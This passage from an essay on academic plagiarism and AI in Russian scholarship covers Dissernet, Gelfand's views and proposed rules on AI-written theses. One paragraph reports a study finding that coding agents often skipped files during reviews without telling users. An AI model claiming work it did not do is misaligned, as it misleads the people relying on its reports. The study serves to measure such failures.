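In the summer of 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited people to use AI agents to test papers accepted by ICML. These agents are language models that can plan a task, run code and act on the results. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. Their agents fully reproduced 266 papers. In 23% of the papers, or roughly 510, at least one claim was found to be false or contested.

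Humans checked only some of these objections. Khamadeev (2026) explains in *Не читал, но осуждаю* that another language model, GLM-5.2, judged the participants' logbooks. Under the rules published by Hugging Face (2026), the organisers verified the prize winners' results. They also contacted authors, who confirmed several errors and in some cases began corrections. The confirmed errors included a flawed theorem and a program that did not compute what its paper described. Other objections proved wrong on review, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Several confirmations among about 510 disputed papers are too few to estimate how many objections were right.

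A commenter replying to ProCreations, the runner-up, found 405 claims in the records that the AI judge had marked as both verified and falsified. In one case, an agent tested a mathematical statement at the exact edge of the range it covered and found that it failed there, while another agent tested mainly inside the range, where it held. The judge accepted both logbooks because it graded each on the evidence it contained, so it was assessing the logbooks more than the papers.

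A smaller study had much better human checking. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers rated 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Each finding cited a place in the paper and a place in the code, so a reader with the right training can compare the two, much as Dissernet's readers compare a thesis with its source.

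An AI report that finds nothing wrong deserves less trust. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it did not tell the user. Agents that skipped files without saying so missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that covered every file.

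Dissernet does not appear to have said publicly whether it uses AI-text detectors or checking agents. Automatic reference lookup would fit its existing routine, because a volunteer could confirm that each flagged source is missing before publication. An AI-text detector would not fit, because a second volunteer repeating the check would only get the same score.

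## What Gelfand proposes for Russian academia

Gelfand does not appear to have published a general programme of reform, and he made none of his known proposals with AI in mind. His fullest statement is *Недобросовестные заимствования в диссертационных работах*, a 2018 article on dishonest borrowing in dissertations, published more than four years before ChatGPT. He gave his views on dissertation councils in his interview with Teplitsa around 2022. He does not seem to have proposed anything on publication targets. His known contribution on journals is his membership of the Academy's commission, which asked journals to retract papers in 2019.

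### Marking what is borrowed

The 2018 article starts from the government's regulation on degrees, which requires the author to write a dissertation independently. Gelfand reads this requirement as absolute. The regulation also requires new results and a personal contribution, but he treats those as separate tests, so a thesis with a real discovery still fails if the author copied the chapter that introduces it. The author must mark every borrowed passage so readers can tell whose text it is.

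In much of the article, Gelfand answers excuses that dissertation councils had accepted. According to one expert opinion, dissertations belong to science and not to literature, so summaries of other people's views need not be original. Gelfand replied that choosing, ordering and commenting on sources are stages of research, which candidates must do themselves. Another council acknowledged extensive copying but let the author keep the degree on the grounds that the copied parts did not affect the novelty of the work. Gelfand made an exception only for standard laboratory methods, where he thought it enough to say that the protocol is standard.

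He also disagreed with a manual recommended by VAK that allowed unmarked copying from official documents on the grounds that nobody holds copyright in them. He argued that such copying takes nothing from an author but still leads readers to think the candidate wrote the passage. This is the argument in the article that applies most directly to language models, although Gelfand did not make the connection. By his reasoning, the lack of a human author would not excuse candidates who present a chatbot's text as their own.

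His rule would presumably require candidates to mark generated passages as they mark quotations, but it doesn't specify how much marked text a thesis may contain. A thesis made up entirely of properly marked quotations would hide nothing from the reader, but nobody would say the candidate had written it independently. The same is true of a generated thesis that is labelled as such.

The rule is much harder to enforce against generated text, because most of Gelfand's examples depend on a second document. A 2011 thesis on eczema reported the same antibody levels, 1.69 ± 0.15 and 4.89 ± 0.18 mg/ml, as a 2005 thesis on psoriasis, but credited the improvement to a different drug. A thesis on treatment after breast surgery kept a passage about precautions for patients with stomach cancer, which its author had copied from a thesis on gastric bleeding. Text that a model generates from scratch would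 not contain such leftovers, because it isn't adapted from a thesis on another disease.

Some checks would still work. A 2016 pharmacy thesis contained a table of drug sales from a 2004 article, with two cities renamed and the date changed to 2013. By then the company named as the source no longer existed, which anyone could have discovered without finding the original article. Gelfand left deep paraphrase out of his analysis, but he noted that it was increasingly replacing direct copying and said it needed its own study.

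### Councils and reputations

Gelfand's main practical proposal is to close the councils that produce false degrees before pursuing famous individuals. The ministry's rule against councils that repeatedly cleared plagiarists applied regardless of how the author had produced the text, but somebody first had to prove the violation to another council or to VAK. Investigators will be able to prove fewer violations in generated theses, unless they can show that references or data are false.

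Pursuing old plagiarism cases may help for a while. Under a rule that the Dissernet team cites, the supervisor of anyone who loses a degree may not sit on a dissertation council or a VAK expert council for five years. A professor who now passes AI-generated theses could therefore lose a seat for having supervised a copied one in 2018. This works only until the time limit for revoking the older degree runs out, so the ministry's plan to shorten that limit would make this approach considerably less effective.

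Gelfand also relies on reputation, since he believes fear of exposure made copying shameful. His colleague Zayakin set out the detailed proposals in *Как возродить институт научной репутации в России* (2022), on reviving scientific reputation in Russia. Besides the plagiarized dissertations, Zayakin counted over 2,000 works with faked data and more than 25,000 people who had helped award degrees for work they knew to be poor. He also linked the decline to the courts, because Dissernet and a partner project had collected dozens of examples of bad forensic work. Exposure can still shame someone who signs a generated thesis, but only if the public can check the accusation.

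### What publications are worth

None of these measures does much about the reasons people buy papers. A candidate for the first research degree needs at least two or three articles in journals on VAK's list, depending on the field, and a candidate for the higher doctorate needs ten or fifteen. A degree opens up further posts, such as a seat on an institute's academic council. Lukina (2024) writes in *Paid publication in the HAC journal* that researchers, as well as graduate students, need articles in VAK-listed journals for their work. Some universities also pay staff bonuses for such articles. HSE University in Moscow compiled its own blacklist of journals to decide which publications qualified.

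Russia has changed its publication requirements since 2022, but not the incentive they create. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government suspended requirements to publish in journals indexed by Scopus and Web of Science. That October, according to TSU's *Conversations About Complex Issues. Part 6*, VAK recommended letting graduate students submit a candidate's dissertation in more forms. A ministry working group also drew up a "white list" of approved journals for measuring researchers' output. Researchers who used to need papers in indexed journals now need them in white-listed journals, and paper mills can sell those papers too.

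In July 2023 the Dissernet team compared the white list with its own list of suspect journals and published the results in *Troitsky Variant*. The white list had about 30,000 journals, about 500 of them Russian, and Dissernet's list had about 1,500. The team took the journals that appeared on both and removed those whose violations were minor or mostly corrected. Among the remaining Russian journals, 11 had gross violations and 24 had significant ones, together about 7% of the Russian part of the white list. The team classed others as having moderate violations and listed foreign journals separately if they had published at least three improper papers by Russian authors.

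Dissernet judges a journal by its stated practices, the improper papers it has published and the record of its editors. The practices have improved since 2016, when about a third of the journals on VAK's list allowed or even required authors to submit a ready-made review of their own manuscript. In 2023 the team found only one white-listed journal with ethical violations of this general kind. The papers are a bigger problem. One medical journal had published at least 18 with improper borrowing and retracted none. Elsewhere, authors had taken measurements of breastfeeding women from a 14-year-old article and presented them as data on cows.

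The worst offenders, including an economics journal with 143 improper papers, were not on the white list. The team welcomed their absence and asked for the 11 journals to be removed and the other 24 to correct their violations. Its count is probably too low, because Dissernet now checks only selected articles and has not repeated its 2016 mass check of about 30,000. Generated papers will lower the count further, since a journal full of them would show few signs of copying. The editors' records would still count against such a journal, although a bad record does not prove that an editor accepted bad papers.

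The article is the team's work and does not identify Gelfand's own opinion. The team also mentioned, with some irony, a government strategy that promised a "state Dissernet" by 2024, and they hoped the state version would have enough experts and pay them well.

### Other Russian answers to AI

Since January 1, 2025, Russia has had a national standard on using AI to prepare scholarly publications. But Galazhinskiy points out in *AI and Research Activity* (2026) that the regulation on degrees still does not mention AI, and that VAK does not require the journals on its list to publish an AI policy. Galazhinskiy is the rector of Tomsk State University and deputy chair of VAK, so this memorandum on dissertations in the social sciences and humanities may be the best guide to future rules.

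The proposal would bar AI from being named as an author, reviewer or official opponent. Candidates could use AI freely for spelling, formatting and translation if a person checks the result. They could also use it to make a first selection of literature, plan a draft or polish the language, but would have to disclose this. The proposal would forbid hidden use of AI in the literature review, the theory and methods, the statement of novelty, the conclusions, reviews and council decisions.

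Galazhinskiy agrees with Gelfand that the literature review must be the candidate's own work, for much the same reason. Gelfand wrote in 2018 that the text of a scholarly work is itself a scientific result, especially in the humanities, where form cannot be separated from content. Galazhinskiy fears that readers will mistake a mature text for mature thinking. But the memorandum forbids only *hidden* use of AI, so it is unclear whether candidates may generate their conclusions if they disclose it, even though the memorandum ends with the principle that scholarly judgment must remain human.

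Enforcement would begin with a compulsory declaration of AI use. Someone who buys a thesis will readily sign a false declaration, but if the council later proves it false, it can punish a clear violation. Because detectors make errors, Galazhinskiy doesn't accept their scores as proof on their own and wants them to prompt only a closer review. The council could then ask for drafts and working materials, or compare how candidates speak with how they write. This is a sensible replacement for text matching, but it depends on examiners wanting to find out how the thesis was written.

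The 24 Academy members who wrote about using AI to prepare papers are all chemists or materials scientists. Twenty are full members and four are corresponding members. Skoltech's rector Gorbunova told Kommersant that people of all ages now use AI as they see fit, and that science needs rules. She compared AI to autocorrect in Word. Gelfand also wants common rules, but her comparison fits chemistry better than history. His exception for standard methods suggests that he might accept more help with wording in a laboratory science, though he has not said so.

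The strictest answer comes from Ivanov, Nesterov and Yanchenko (2024), three teachers at Samara University, who hold that generative AI has no place in preparing qualifying or scientific work. Like Gelfand, they start from the requirement of independence, but he asked for borrowed text to be marked, while they reject generated text altogether. In support, they cite a 2009 lawsuit in which a woman sought to recover her advance from a company that had written her a poor candidate's thesis. The court declared the contract void because a dissertation has to be the author's own work. In a more recent case, a Moscow court awarded money to a dissatisfied customer who had ordered a "sample" doctoral thesis in medicine.

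A ban is clear, but it would mostly restrain people who obey rules, and the authorities have shown little desire to punish those who don't. The teachers recall that the science minister saw no need to punish Zhadan, the student who generated his graduation thesis with AI, because he had tested the system's strength. In *Бывает ли много интеллекта*, a Russian soil science journal takes a milder approach and asks authors not to use AI, at least for now.

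In *Кризис авторства в медицинских диссертациях*, Kazantsev (2026), a military doctor and heart surgeon, proposes going back to something like an examination. Candidates would write the conclusion of their thesis in a supervised room, on a computer without access to chatbots, while several cameras recorded them for four to six academic hours. The text would be published as an appendix to the thesis. This is the only one of these proposals that tests the author directly and needs no earlier text for comparison. Candidates could memorize a generated conclusion, but they would at least have to understand it well enough to write it again. The choice of room matters more, because Kazantsev would let dissertation councils provide it, so a corrupt council could run the test for its own candidates. His other suggested venues, national libraries and accredited universities, would be safer.

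Kazantsev's second proposal would probably do harm. It would multiply the number of publications that candidates need and set a minimum h-index (the largest number *h* for which an author has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each) of 5–7 for a candidate of medical sciences and 15–20 for a doctor of medical sciences. Degree holders would also have to confirm their degrees periodically, and could lose them for publishing too little. Kazantsev argues that citations are harder to fake over many years than the text of one thesis. That may be true of one person working alone, but paper mills already sell authorship, and language models make it easy to produce papers that cite the mills' customers. Gelfand shares Kazantsev's concern about false medical findings, but higher quotas would give doctors who do little research a new reason to buy papers.

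### The dispute at the Kharkevich Institute

Nearly all these reforms rely on institutions that may protect offenders. The Kharkevich Institute, where Gelfand worked when he wrote the 2018 article, shows how that could happen even at a respected centre. The ministry had ended its director's contract despite opposition from the scientists, and some of them left. In November 2024 the institute elected a new academic council, the body of senior staff that helps govern it. Rostovtsev described the election in T-invariant's *You don't even represent us*.

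Staff voted by secret ballot over two days. According to Rostovtsev, the chairman of the trade union committee signed the ballot papers in place of the elected counting commission, and some employees doubted that the papers had been kept secure before the count. One candidate officially received two votes, although at least seven people said they had voted for them. Five employees asked for a new election and reported pressure to withdraw their signatures, and one of the five withdrew theirs.

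The council's new acting chairman had already faced a plagiarism case, in which a dissertation council in Tyumen found unattributed borrowing in his candidate's thesis and unanimously recommended that the ministry revoke the degree. A Dissernet expert concluded that the new academic secretary's thesis, defended in 2013, was probably a reworded version of an earlier doctoral thesis, with synonyms and stock phrases replacing the original wording. An outside professor of economics found much of the secretary's text meaningless.

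The institute does not appear to have answered these allegations publicly. Its rules allow anyone with a degree in any field to sit on the council, and the director can appoint some members without an election. The acting chairman had been contesting the Tyumen decision in court for almost a year, and the employees say he threatened to sue them for defamation. The missing votes are hard to prove because the ballot was secret. Rostovtsev co-founded Dissernet and has worked at the institute, so he is not a neutral observer. Even he describes most of the council's ordinary members as outstanding scientists.

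Defenders of reform can point to the same case, in which a council in another city examined the chairman's thesis and ruled against him. That is a good argument for sending cases away from the institutions involved. Most of Dissernet's applications have succeeded, so such decisions are not rare. Scholars have also attempted reform from within. Navalny reported on his blog that members of VAK's expert councils had demanded the removal of colleagues implicated in the dissertation trade, saying they had not agreed to join "the same corporation as crooks and falsifiers".

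Outside councils still need evidence and time, and the case against the secretary's thesis lacked both. The Russian State Library had a copy but had not digitized it, so for years no program could check it. Rewording had removed most of the direct matches, and the suspicion rested largely on grammatical slips and an economist's judgement. By the election, more than eleven years had passed since the defence, so the ten-year limit would have ruled out an application even with better evidence.
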